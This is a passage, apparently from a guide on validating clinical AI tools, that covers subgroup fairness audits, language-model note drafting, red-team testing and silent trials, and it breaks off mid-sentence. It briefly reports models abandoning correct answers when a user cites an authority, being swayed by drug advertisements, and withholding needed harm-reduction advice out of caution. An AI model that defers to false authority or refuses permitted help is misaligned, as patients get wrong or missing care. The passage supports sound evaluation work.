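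An audit usually compares sensitivity, the false-positive rate and calibration between groups. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool flags, or 100% minus specificity. Calibration is equal if, in every group, 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have or develop the condition. Computer scientists call equal sensitivity "equal opportunity", and equal sensitivity and specificity together "equalised odds".

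Suppose a tool gives every patient a predicted risk of either 50% or 10%, and flags those at 50%. The table shows its results in 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 50% (flagged) | 500 patients, 250 ill | 100 patients, 50 ill |
| Predicted risk 10% (not flagged) | 500 patients, 50 ill | 900 patients, 90 ill |
| Disease frequency | 30% | 14% |
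| Sensitivity | 250 of 300 (83%) | 50 of 140 (36%) |
| False-positive rate | 250 of 700 (36%) | 50 of 860 (6%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it misses most of the younger patients who are ill, and its false alarm rate is six times as high in older patients as in younger ones.

Now suppose the developers equalise the errors, so that sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate 20% in both groups. The chance that a flagged patient is ill follows from

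odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate

A flag therefore multiplies the odds of disease by four in both groups. For older patients, the odds rise from 30:70 to 120:70, a risk of 63%. For younger patients, they rise from 14:86 to 56:86, a risk of 39%. If the tool shows the same predicted risk for every flagged patient, that risk must be wrong for at least one group. A tool can have equal calibration and equal error rates only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the tool makes no mistakes. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) cites a 2016 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues for this conflict.

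*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice between measures a policy choice. That choice should depend on the intended use. The team should compare sensitivity across groups if a flag leads to a quick check, and the false-positive rate if it leads to a risky treatment. If doctors read the predicted risk itself, it must be calibrated for each group.

### Auditing a sepsis model by age

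Tuttle and colleagues reported per-patient results by age for version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at Tufts, using a threshold of 25 for all patients. The last two rows are calculated from their figures.

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Sepsis cases | 54 (0.7%) | 445 (2.7%) | 550 (7.0%) |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
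| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| PPV | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Cases missed | 35 | 183 | 181 |
| False alarms (approximate) | 64 | 1,400 | 2,300 |

The model caught only 19 of the 54 cases in patients under 34, a proportion of 0.352, so the team should first check how much chance could explain the low figure. The standard error is √(0.352 × 0.648 ÷ 54), or 0.065. The 95% confidence interval is 0.352 ± 1.96 × 0.065, or roughly 22% to 48%.

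For patients over 69, the interval is about 63% to 71%. The team can conclude that this threshold catches a smaller share of sepsis cases in young patients than in old ones, and very probably catches less than half of the young patients' cases. It can't tell whether the model misses just over half of those cases or more than three-quarters. Narrowing the margin for young patients to five points either way would take about 350 cases, which means about 16 months of records instead of the 11 weeks in the study.

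The model ranks young patients well despite its low sensitivity for them. Their AUROC is 0.87, but probably few of them ever score as high as 25. A lower threshold would catch more cases in this group, and a specificity of 99.2% leaves room for some extra false alarms. The ranking is weakest in patients over 69, although sensitivity is highest for them. They account for about a quarter of the encounters and 60% of the false alarms, and raising the threshold would reduce those false alarms only by missing more cases.

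Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar between racial groups. Sensitivity was 63.1% in White patients and 59.7% in Black patients, but only 77 of the cases were in Black patients. The data are compatible with sensitivity in Black patients being anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 8 points higher than in White patients, so the audit found no clear gap but can't rule out a serious one.

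The 54 cases may also leave out young patients whose sepsis no doctor recognised, so the team's chart review should include this age group.

### What developers report, and why children need their own tests

Hospitals can rarely look up results like these before they buy a product. Walston and colleagues found that only 77 of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products reported both the size of each patient group and the results for it. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group. Many studies are also too small. A tuberculosis study needs at least 139 infected patients of each sex to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. Of 21 datasets, 14 may not have met their required sample size.

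Regulators' documents give even less detail. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public approval documents of 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report their ages. Reporting has improved somewhat since then. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 15.5% reported race or ethnicity and 43.5% reported sex. A manufacturer may have results that it left out of the public summary, so a hospital should ask for them.

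The gap matters especially for children, because a tool built on data from adults can be wrong about what is normal for a child. A healthy baby's heart rate would be alarming in an adult, and the growth plates in a child's bones can look like fractures. In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) examined 149 devices labelled for use in children. The documents showed that 28 had been tested on groups that included children and 22 on adults only. This information was missing for the other 99.

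A tool labelled for paediatric use may not have been tested on children. The FDA counts patients up to 21 as paediatric when it regulates devices, and results from 20-year-olds are weak evidence of how a tool will perform on toddlers. A children's ward needs a separate validation with results by age band. If it has too few cases, it could pool them with those of other children's hospitals.

### Whether corrections survive a move to a new hospital

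Most published corrections for bias appear to work where their developers tried them. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. About 85% reported less bias, but none tested a correction in real clinical care. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 studies, four of which had a full external validation. Only one of those four dealt with a patient characteristic, skin colour, while the others dealt with differences between laboratories, hospitals or surgeons.

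The most common suggestion for closing performance gaps between groups is to add more data, but this does not reliably work. Tan and colleagues trained intensive care models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly all reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding data from a hospital with more patients from the affected group did not reliably help. Some of this may be noise, since "Other" made up about 5% of that hospital's patients, or about 20 in a test set of 400.

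Tan and colleagues recommend choosing the added data carefully and then recalibrating, but their results give reason to be cautious about recalibrating. With the worst choice of data, it increased the average loss of accuracy from 4.1 to 5.9 points for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 points for patients in the "Other" group. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* similarly found that applying one correction to everybody improved overall calibration but widened the differences between groups.

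Retraining a model on local patients can improve its overall performance without closing the gaps between patient groups. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) took a model from Stanford that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery and applied it at the US Veterans Health Administration. The model had performed equally well across groups at Stanford. Among the veterans, its AUROC was 0.63 for patients who had taken opioids before surgery and 0.68 for those who had not. Retraining it on veterans raised the overall AUROC from 0.70 to 0.82, but a gap between these two groups remained.

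Mottez and colleagues had a better result when they retrained the last stage of a chest X-ray model with additional examples that were under-represented or whose predictions were uncertain. They report smaller gaps by sex, age and race at both Stanford and a Boston hospital. However, they measured gaps in average positive predictive value, which tends to be higher where a disease is more common, so part of any gap may reflect differences in disease frequency rather than the model's errors.

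Addressing the cause of the bias seems to help. Lee and colleagues showed the heart software its 15 Black patients more often during training, which cut the gap from 0.050 to 0.003 on people from the original source. At a London hospital, the same correction slightly lowered the scores of both groups. The researchers knew from earlier work that much of the bias came from parts of the image outside the heart. When they also cropped the scans to the heart, the London scores rose from 0.886 to 0.928 for White patients and from 0.879 to 0.920 for Black patients. This is stronger evidence of better accuracy for both groups than of a smaller gap, because the uncorrected gap in London was only 0.007 and the test had just 84 patients.

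Making a model less able to recognise race may not close the performance gaps between groups either. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026) found in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* that the parts of a network that encoded race most weakly produced the largest gaps.

A hospital can set a separate threshold for each group without changing the model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes software that searches for thresholds that bring the chosen error rates close together. Making the rates exactly equal may require choosing at random between two thresholds for some patients, which would be hard to justify in clinical care. Separate thresholds by race are much more contentious than separate thresholds by age, which are fairly easy to defend on medical grounds. US law prohibits both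 race and age discrimination in healthcare, so an American hospital should get legal advice first.

Group thresholds are also unlikely to transfer between hospitals. For patients who had taken opioids before surgery, the lowest threshold at which the opioid model was useful was about 0.2 at Stanford and about 0.5 among the veterans. Each hospital would have to set its own thresholds and repeat the audit after launch. El Arab and colleagues found little standardisation for such audits.

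Excluding a group from the tool's use doesn't depend on a correction working, but that group loses any benefit. At Tufts, excluding patients under 34 would remove about 83 flags, 19 of them correct, which is the highest share of correct flags in the three age groups. Lowering the threshold for patients under 34, and testing the change on new patients, makes more sense. Nobody has tested the X-ray tool on children, so the hospital should keep the age filter and show staff "not scored" on every child's film.

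## Testing tools built on language models

A local validation compares a tool's score or flag with what happened to the patient. A language model that drafts notes for doctors to check and sign, such as discharge summaries, produces text instead, so the team can't set a threshold or calculate an AUROC. Before the team can measure how well the model works, it has to decide what counts as an error in a note and which errors matter.

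### Why free text needs different tests

Two doctors can summarise the same hospital stay in different words and both be right, so no single text is the correct answer. Researchers often score a summary with software that measures how much wording it shares with one written by a doctor. This is inexpensive, but it can give a high score to a summary with a dangerous error, because "has a penicillin allergy" and "has no penicillin allergy" share nearly all their words.

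The two main kinds of error are hallucinations and omissions. A reader who doubts an invented diagnosis can check the record, but an omission is harder to notice because everything in the text may be true.

The output can also change from one run to the next, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The same record can produce a sound note the first time and a faulty one the second.

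The vendor may also replace the underlying model without telling the hospital. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes a test at a 290-bed Japanese hospital where the investigators had no access to the model's version or settings because the vendor managed them. If the vendor changes the model, such a hospital can't tell whether its test results still apply. The contract should require the vendor to name the version and announce changes, and the team should keep its test cases so it can rerun them.

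### What researchers have measured so far

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) reviews 247 studies found in a January 2025 search. Accuracy was the most common subject (143 studies, 57.9%). Only 23 studies measured the control of harmful information, 17 measured robustness (such as consistent answers), two measured privacy and none measured security. The review also counts 93 studies of "fairness and inclusiveness". But it sorted studies by keywords, and the keywords for that category include "concise" and "comprehensive", so probably far fewer studies compared groups of patients.

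Studies of clinical summaries written by language models have rarely examined errors closely. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader et al., 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Six (20%) analysed the model's failures, two tested the model on outside data and one analysed risks to patients. Ten relied on automated measures alone. More than half used radiology reports, which are short and orderly compared with the record of a three-week hospital stay.

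In the specialty review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 19 of 31 studies (61%) reported incomplete answers and 10 (32%) reported fabricated content. These are percentages of studies, not answers, so they don't show how often a model makes such errors. In most of the studies, researchers asked each question only once.

Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues (2026) rated all 36 studies in their review, *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, at high risk of bias, and only six were prospective. The models' errors tended towards too much intervention. In one study, GPT-4 recommended a clot-dissolving drug too readily in 11 of 105 stroke cases. This tendency is dangerous because the drug can cause bleeding in the brain, and a test that only checks whether the model knows the right treatment would miss it.

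### Drawing the cases and defining the errors

The test should use the hospital's own recent records, drawn at random from every department that will use the tool. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* used nearly all the finished discharge letters from one week of April 2025 at a Dutch hospital, giving 292 pairs of AI and physician summaries from 16 departments. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) drew 100 stays at random in San Francisco, but only from stays of three to six days. Longer stays are probably a harder test because there is more for a summary to leave out.

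Both studies compared the model's summaries with doctors' summaries, which also contain errors. Without that comparison, a hospital can't tell whether a drafting tool makes its notes better or worse. In the San Francisco study, two physicians graded each text without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written it.

Graders also need a fixed list of error types. For discharge summaries, it might look like this:

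| Error | Invented example | Does checking the record reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The summary lists warfarin, which the patient never took | Yes |
| Omission | It leaves out a biopsy result that is still pending | Only if the grader reads the whole record |
| Wrong status | It presents an ulcer that healed years ago as active | Yes, if the grader checks dates |
| Wrong number | It gives a dose of 10 mg instead of 1.0 mg | Yes |
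| Inherited error | It repeats a false allergy from an old note | No, because the record contains the same error |

Quick ratings from users can't replace this work. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries positive and 75 negative, and their comments mentioned missing and erroneous information. But a busy doctor can give a fluent summary a positive rating without checking the record to see what it left out.

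### Grading severity

An error count is a poor measure of danger because it gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a missing allergy. In the Kenyan primary care study, Agweyu and colleagues found that 99% of GPT-4o's responses from 2024 agreed with local guidelines, but the physicians on the panel graded 37 of the 115 potentially harmful responses as major safety concerns and the rest as minor. Most of those 37 would not have been detected by a score for following guidelines.

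In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed method, and they tested newer models until June 2026. They started with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (severe harm if done) to 9 (severe harm if left out). A model makes a severe error if it recommends an action rated 1 or leaves out an action rated 9. An action counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed, which prevents one physician's opinion from deciding the matter but probably undercounts serious errors.

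The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical search tools. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a team that looks only for invented facts would miss most of them.

Clinicians have time to grade only a limited number of texts, so researchers increasingly use a second language model as the judge. The NOHARM team's automated judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 and 0.78 respectively). But *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge, GPT-5, gave too much credit to replies that sounded sympathetic but left out a safety step. GPT-5 was also one of the 11 models tested and came second. A hospital can use an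 automated judge for routine cases if clinicians grade a random sample of them and every high-risk case.

### Repeating runs, changing the wording and looking for trouble

Testing a tool once per case is not enough, because a language model can answer the same case differently each time. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports a Mount Sinai experiment with 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Runs were compared in matched groups of ten, and in only 80.4% of groups did the model give the same type of answer every time. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to a case in 10% of runs, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing it, and ten runs have a 65% chance.

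The wording of a request can also change the answer. The NOHARM study included ten variants of each of its 100 cases, with changes to details that should not have affected the advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

A false hint can do more damage. In *Evaluating the Impact of Authoritative and Subjective Cues*, five leading models always gave the right answer to a neutral question about when to use the drug aripiprazole. Accuracy fell to 45% when the user offered a wrong answer from memory and to 1% when the user attributed the wrong answer to an authority. The drop may be different for other questions, since this was a single question, but the test is easy to copy. The team can add "the consultant thinks this is viral" to cases of bacterial infection and see whether the advice changes.

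A random sample will contain few emergencies, so the team should also write high-risk cases, a practice known as red teaming. Feier and colleagues, who work for the health software company John Snow Labs, ran 690 such scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The hospital's hazard analysis is a good source of further scenarios, such as two patients with the same name or a drug that doctors stopped because of a reaction.

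### A hospital record assistant that invented details

Epic's IP Insights summarises the records of hospital inpatients. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of the tool by Bodanki and colleagues at a seven-hospital health system. The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 single statements and built an automated detector to find the unsupported ones. The detector flagged 11.79% of the statements, or about seven of the 60 in an average summary.

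The true figure could be a few points lower or higher. The researchers checked the detector against physicians on only five summaries. These contained 295 statements, and the detector and the physicians disagreed on about nine. If all nine were false alarms, the rate in the larger set might be nearer 9%. The researchers also don't report how severe the errors were, so a slightly wrong date may count as much as an invented diagnosis.

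The Japanese study cites a much lower hallucination rate of 1.47% from research on GPT-4 summaries of consultations, where 44% of the hallucinations were graded as major. The two rates come from different tasks and methods, so they don't show that GPT-4 was safer. A low error rate per statement can also leave many summaries with errors. If 1% of statements are false and errors occur independently, about 45% of summaries with 60 statements contain at least one false statement.

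When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% had the same meaning as before. The assistant also used an average of 5.8% of the patient's notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be unfair because hospital notes repeat much of the same information. Finding out would require checking whether the unused notes contained something the next doctor needed.

### Why examination scores predict safety poorly

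Vendors often quote scores on medical licensing exams, but these are limited evidence of how a tool will perform in clinical use. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, leaves out most irrelevant detail and usually lists the correct answer among the options, whereas a real patient record may lack the key fact or contradict itself. Exams also give most questions equal weight, although confusing two rashes is less serious than missing a heart attack. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a tool leaves out something important, such as a follow-up appointment, when it writes its own text.

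UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to errors and manipulation. All 16 models in the study did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on MedGuard. This is consistent with the argument that medical knowledge doesn't ensure safety, but it doesn't prove it, because MedGuard may simply be harder. Finding that the models with the best exam scores were often not the safest would be stronger evidence.

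Some of MedGuard's scoring is also debatable. A model counts as fair if its predictions of death risk or healthcare costs stay the same when only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity changes. Death rates differ by sex, so some changes in the predictions could be correct. The average score of 0.11 for race is harder to explain this way.

### Which older findings newer models have overtaken

In the NOHARM study, the leading models of mid-2026 scored higher on their own than generalist physicians did, including physicians with help from GPT-5.4. The infectious-disease review's conclusion that even the best models fell short of experts therefore no longer holds as a general claim about written advice. Most of the studies in that review tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The NOHARM comparison somewhat favours the models, because the judge often counted an action as missing if the text only implied it, and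 doctors writing to colleagues leave many obvious steps unsaid. The physicians were also not specialists in the cases they answered.

Error rates from 2023 and 2024 are therefore poor estimates for a tool bought now, and the figures from June 2026 may already be too high for newer models. But a lower rate in a later study doesn't always mean that the model has improved. In the 2025 trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts, which warned clinicians of a possible mistake, and judged 4.2% of them unsafe to some degree. In the earlier study, 7.8% of responses were judged potentially harmful, but that rate covered all kinds of responses, so the two figures are not comparable.

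The types of error have changed less than the error rates. Incomplete answers were the most common problem in the infectious-disease review, and omissions were still the main problem in 2026. Irrelevant wording also still affects the answers.

### Patients who use chatbots themselves

A hospital may want to offer a chatbot on its website, and many patients will use a public one anyway. No clinician checks the answers before patients read them, so the error rate matters more. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2026, physicians graded 888 answers that four public chatbots gave to 222 patient questions. They judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

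That study graded the answers but didn't measure what patients did with them. A patient may ignore bad advice, or may get it because they left out a symptom that a nurse would have asked about. Informal wording doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. In one study in the infectious-disease review, models did better on questions in the style of social media (92%) than on formal questions about guidelines (69%).

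Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers declined significantly between 2022 and 2025. In a 2026 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, however, every model tested gave clearer disclaimers and more urgent referrals when the question was more urgent. Matching warnings to urgency is arguably better than putting one on every answer, because people soon stop reading warnings they always see. A hospital should test whether its chatbot sends someone with chest pain to emergency care, even when they mention the pain only in passing.

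Advertising is a newer risk. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. The hospital should keep all advertising out of its chatbot.

### Tools that act in several steps

An agent that arranges follow-up might read the record, look up a guideline, choose a clinic and send the referral. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026) reviews 113 publications and sorts the failures of such tools into seven groups, including faulty reasoning, misuse of other software and loss of information about the patient. A mistake in one step can carry over into all later steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 82% of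 the time, assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

The final text may look perfect even if the agent opened the wrong patient's record, so graders need a log of every step. They should also deliberately introduce faults during the task. For example, the hospital can give its agent two records with the same name and different birth dates and see whether it stops. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) cites a test of six language models, covering 1.2 million requests to record systems, in which the models frequently failed to notice that a patient's identity did not match.

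Extra steps can also improve accuracy when they check earlier work. Gorenshtein and colleagues report that a system of three cooperating agents raised accuracy in interpreting nerve and muscle tests from 62.6% to 92.2%, though the result comes from the lead reviewer's own earlier study. In the NOHARM study, teams of models from different companies outperformed a single company's models reviewing their own work, but only when a strong model produced the final answer.

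Stanford uses an agent daily to draft hospital discharge summaries. *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, in Healthcare Purchasing News, reports that physicians found some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and generally rated the risk as low. Hughes, writing for TechTarget, quotes the researchers' conclusion that such agents may be safe to deploy "with appropriate guardrails". These findings support agents whose drafts a physician can edit or ignore more than agents that send referrals themselves.

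### Retrieval, rules and abstention

In retrieval, the software searches trusted documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same models with and without access to searchable guidelines. Hallucinations, as counted by an automated judge, fell from 42% to 4% with retrieval. Accuracy improved mostly in the weaker models, so a hospital with a strong model should expect retrieval to improve its sourcing more than its accuracy. The four clinical search tools in the NOHARM study also had the lowest rates of severe error, although their makers had tuned them for medicine in other ways too.

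Retrieval fails when the search misses the right passage, which happened for about 8% of the guideline questions. It also can't correct a false source. If a patient's record lists a false allergy, a summary that repeats the error will still match the record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine leading models, using more than a million prompts, in which the models sometimes repeated false medical claims from realistic hospital notes.

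Rule-based checks are fixed tests that a draft must pass before anyone sees it, such as whether it has every required field. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran added five types of check to several models. Without the checks, 24.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's outputs broke the rules on 2,935 scenarios from three hospitals. When the software withheld outputs that broke the rules and referred them to a clinician, none reached the user.

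An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of these outputs without knowing which had passed. Five of the 30 that had passed were potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically, because of errors such as a misread laboratory result. With one reviewer and 30 outputs, the true share of harmful outputs among those that pass could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Still, a tool advertised as having "0% violations" can give dangerous advice, because rules that catch a missing dose often miss one that is plausible but wrong.

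Abstention means that the tool declines to answer. In the same review, none of the 20 outputs that the checks intercepted were harmful, but all of them lacked critical information, since they mostly told the user to consult a clinician. That is fine if a clinician is available within minutes, but otherwise not answering can also put the patient at risk. In the NOHARM study, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model's advice.

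Misplaced caution can also harm patients. *IatroBench* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 4 to score the harm from what a model leaves out. In one scenario on harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while four of the other five models scored 0.2 or less. A team that gives a model the option to decline should therefore count the useful answers lost as well as the errors prevented.

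Written reminders are the easiest remedy to apply. In the Mount Sinai experiment that Nordqvist reports, 20 models received unsafe instructions in 601 prepared cases. A short reminder to verify or escalate such requests helped 19 of the models and reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, which is still far too many for a tool that works unsupervised. In the MedGuard tests, safety instructions gave only limited and inconsistent improvements. Perhaps the Mount Sinai reminder worked better because it addressed the specific fault being tested, while MedGuard covered many faults.

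### How many errors reach the record

Suppose the drafting tool writes 1,000 notes a day and 20 of them (2%) contain a serious error. If doctors catch 60% of these when they review the drafts, they correct 12, and the other eight enter the record uncorrected every day, or about 2,900 a year.

A better model won't necessarily reduce that number. If the vendor halves the error rate to 1% but doctors grow less careful and catch only 20% of the errors, eight a day still get through. Such a drop in care is a realistic worry, since Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents edited AI-generated summaries less than physician-written ones, even though senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

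Whether eight serious errors a day is acceptable depends partly on how often doctors make them without the tool. If doctors writing their own notes make a serious error in 1% of them, the hospital already has ten a day.

The team also has to grade enough drafts to estimate the error rate precisely. Four serious errors in 200 drafts give a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. At 1,000 drafts a day, that is 8 to 50 drafts with serious errors before review. Even if graders find no serious errors in 300 drafts, the true rate could still be about 1%, or ten a day.

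## Running the tool silently before it affects care

Most of the tests described so far use stored records, which staff have had days or weeks to complete and correct. A tool in daily use has only the data available when it runs. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on live data with its outputs hidden from clinicians, as version 2 of the Epic sepsis model did at Tufts.

### What live data reveal

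Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 10 a.m. and enters it at 2 p.m. under the original time. In a test on stored records, the reading seems to have been available at 10 a.m., so a warning based on it is counted as coming at 10:15. On the ward, that warning would have come after 2 p.m.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such differences matter. The team's model at the University of Michigan predicted which inpatients would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They had built it on a research database that received records between a day and a week late, so live use required a second data feed with a delay of under eight hours. The model then scored 26,864 hospital stays over a year without clinicians seeing the results.

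The AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on stored data from the year before, a difference small enough to be chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (lower is better), worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. To find the cause, the researchers could wait until the live year's records reached the research database and run the model on them again. The patients are the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the data feed. Ötles and colleagues attributed most of the decline to the feed rather than to changes in patients or care, even though they were comparing years on either side of the start of the pandemic.

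*DEPLOYR* describes silent trials of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on stored data, partly because some information that appeared to be available in the database wasn't there when the models ran.

Patients and record-keeping also change over time. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicted missed MRI appointments, in which the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. The model relied most on the recorded reason for the appointment, which staff left out for about 13–15% of appointments in 2015–2019 but 5–6% later.

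### A fault in the image format

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a much worse problem from a silent trial in Toronto of a model that reads ultrasound images of babies' swollen kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50, no better than chance, on images from new patients in late 2020, when the model flagged every kidney.

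The team first suspected that the model did poorly because the patients were younger than those in the original data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUROC reached 0.91.

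The 0.91 is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated the 75 images of blocked kidneys in the second trial as independent, though they came from only 28 children.

### The steps of a silent trial

**The team fixes the protocol and the criteria for going live.** The protocol names the software version, the patients, the outcome and the length of the trial. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, clinical experts at Duke help set targets relative to current care before anyone builds a model, and the measures include alerts per shift and the time each alert takes. For the X-ray tool, the criteria might be a sensitivity of at least 95% on films taken before treatment, a score within two minutes for 99% of films, and no more than 15 flags a day.

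The team should ask early what approval it needs. A silent trial in Greater Manchester counted as a service evaluation and did not require formal ethical approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that such studies in the United States typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but that the review board must also decide whether the software is a medical device.

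Engineers link the frozen version of the tool to the live data feed and record how often inputs are late, missing or in the wrong format. Someone should also check a sample of the inputs against the patients' records by hand. Deliberately causing a network failure will show whether films without a score appear as "not scored".

**The team should hide the tool's outputs.** A flag can affect care even if nobody sees it. If the X-ray tool writes to the field that sorts the reading list, it will change the order of the films. The team should log in as a radiologist, a ward doctor and a nurse to check that flags are invisible to each of them and don't change their work. Hiding the outputs leaves the real reading order unchanged, so the team has to use the recorded arrival and reading times to simulate how long films would have waited with the tool switched on.

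**Independent reviewers verify the outcomes.** They decide which patients had the condition without seeing the tool's outputs. They have to include patients the tool didn't flag, or they won't find the cases it missed. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 500 of 10,000 encounters and reviewers confirm sepsis in 108 of those. They also check 950 of the 9,500 unflagged encounters and find seven cases, which suggests about 70 in all. The estimated sensitivity is then 108 ÷ 178, or 61%. But each of the seven cases counts as ten in this estimate, so chance alone could put the true sensitivity anywhere from about 43% to 79%.

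**Clinicians should help examine the tool's failures.** They can often tell whether a false alarm came from an old scar, a mislabelled film or a patient who was in fact getting worse. They can also judge whether correct alerts came early enough. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes comparing the time of the first alert with when the patient's condition changed and when clinicians recognised the change. For example, reviewers might conclude that a patient deteriorated between 8 and 11 a.m. and that the doctor noticed at 1 p.m. An alert at 7 a.m. would have predicted the deterioration, one at noon would have given the doctor an hour's warning, and one at 2 p.m. would have been too late to help. The comparison is only valid while the outputs are hidden, because a visible alert could prompt the doctor to check the patient.

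The Manchester trial **adjusted the threshold** for a tool that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports how the team chose which abnormalities should move a film up the reading list. They ran the tool silently on 13,802 films requested by general practitioners at seven NHS trusts and tested it on stored films from 1,282 patients with lung cancer.

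| Abnormalities that trigger a flag | Stored cancer films flagged | General practice films flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians chose 32. If 1% of the general practice films showed a cancer, as the researchers assumed, using 41 would have caught about two more cancers and flagged about 2,250 more films.

Using stored cancer films avoided a long wait for enough new cases and is a sensible way to choose a setting, but it provides weaker evidence of safety. The researchers did not check which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, and they left out stored films whose original reports described no abnormality. The 95.9% therefore doesn't measure how well the tool finds cancers that radiologists overlook.

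The team then compares the results with the criteria it set at the start and decides what to do. It can put the tool into use, narrow the intended use, fix a fault and repeat the trial, or reject the tool. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends that each move to the next stage also have named clinical and technical owners, a way to reverse it and a record of unresolved risks. If the team has changed the threshold or the model, it needs to test the change on new patients, as in Toronto.

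### How many patients the trial needs

The number of cases needed to estimate a sensitivity with 95% confidence is approximately

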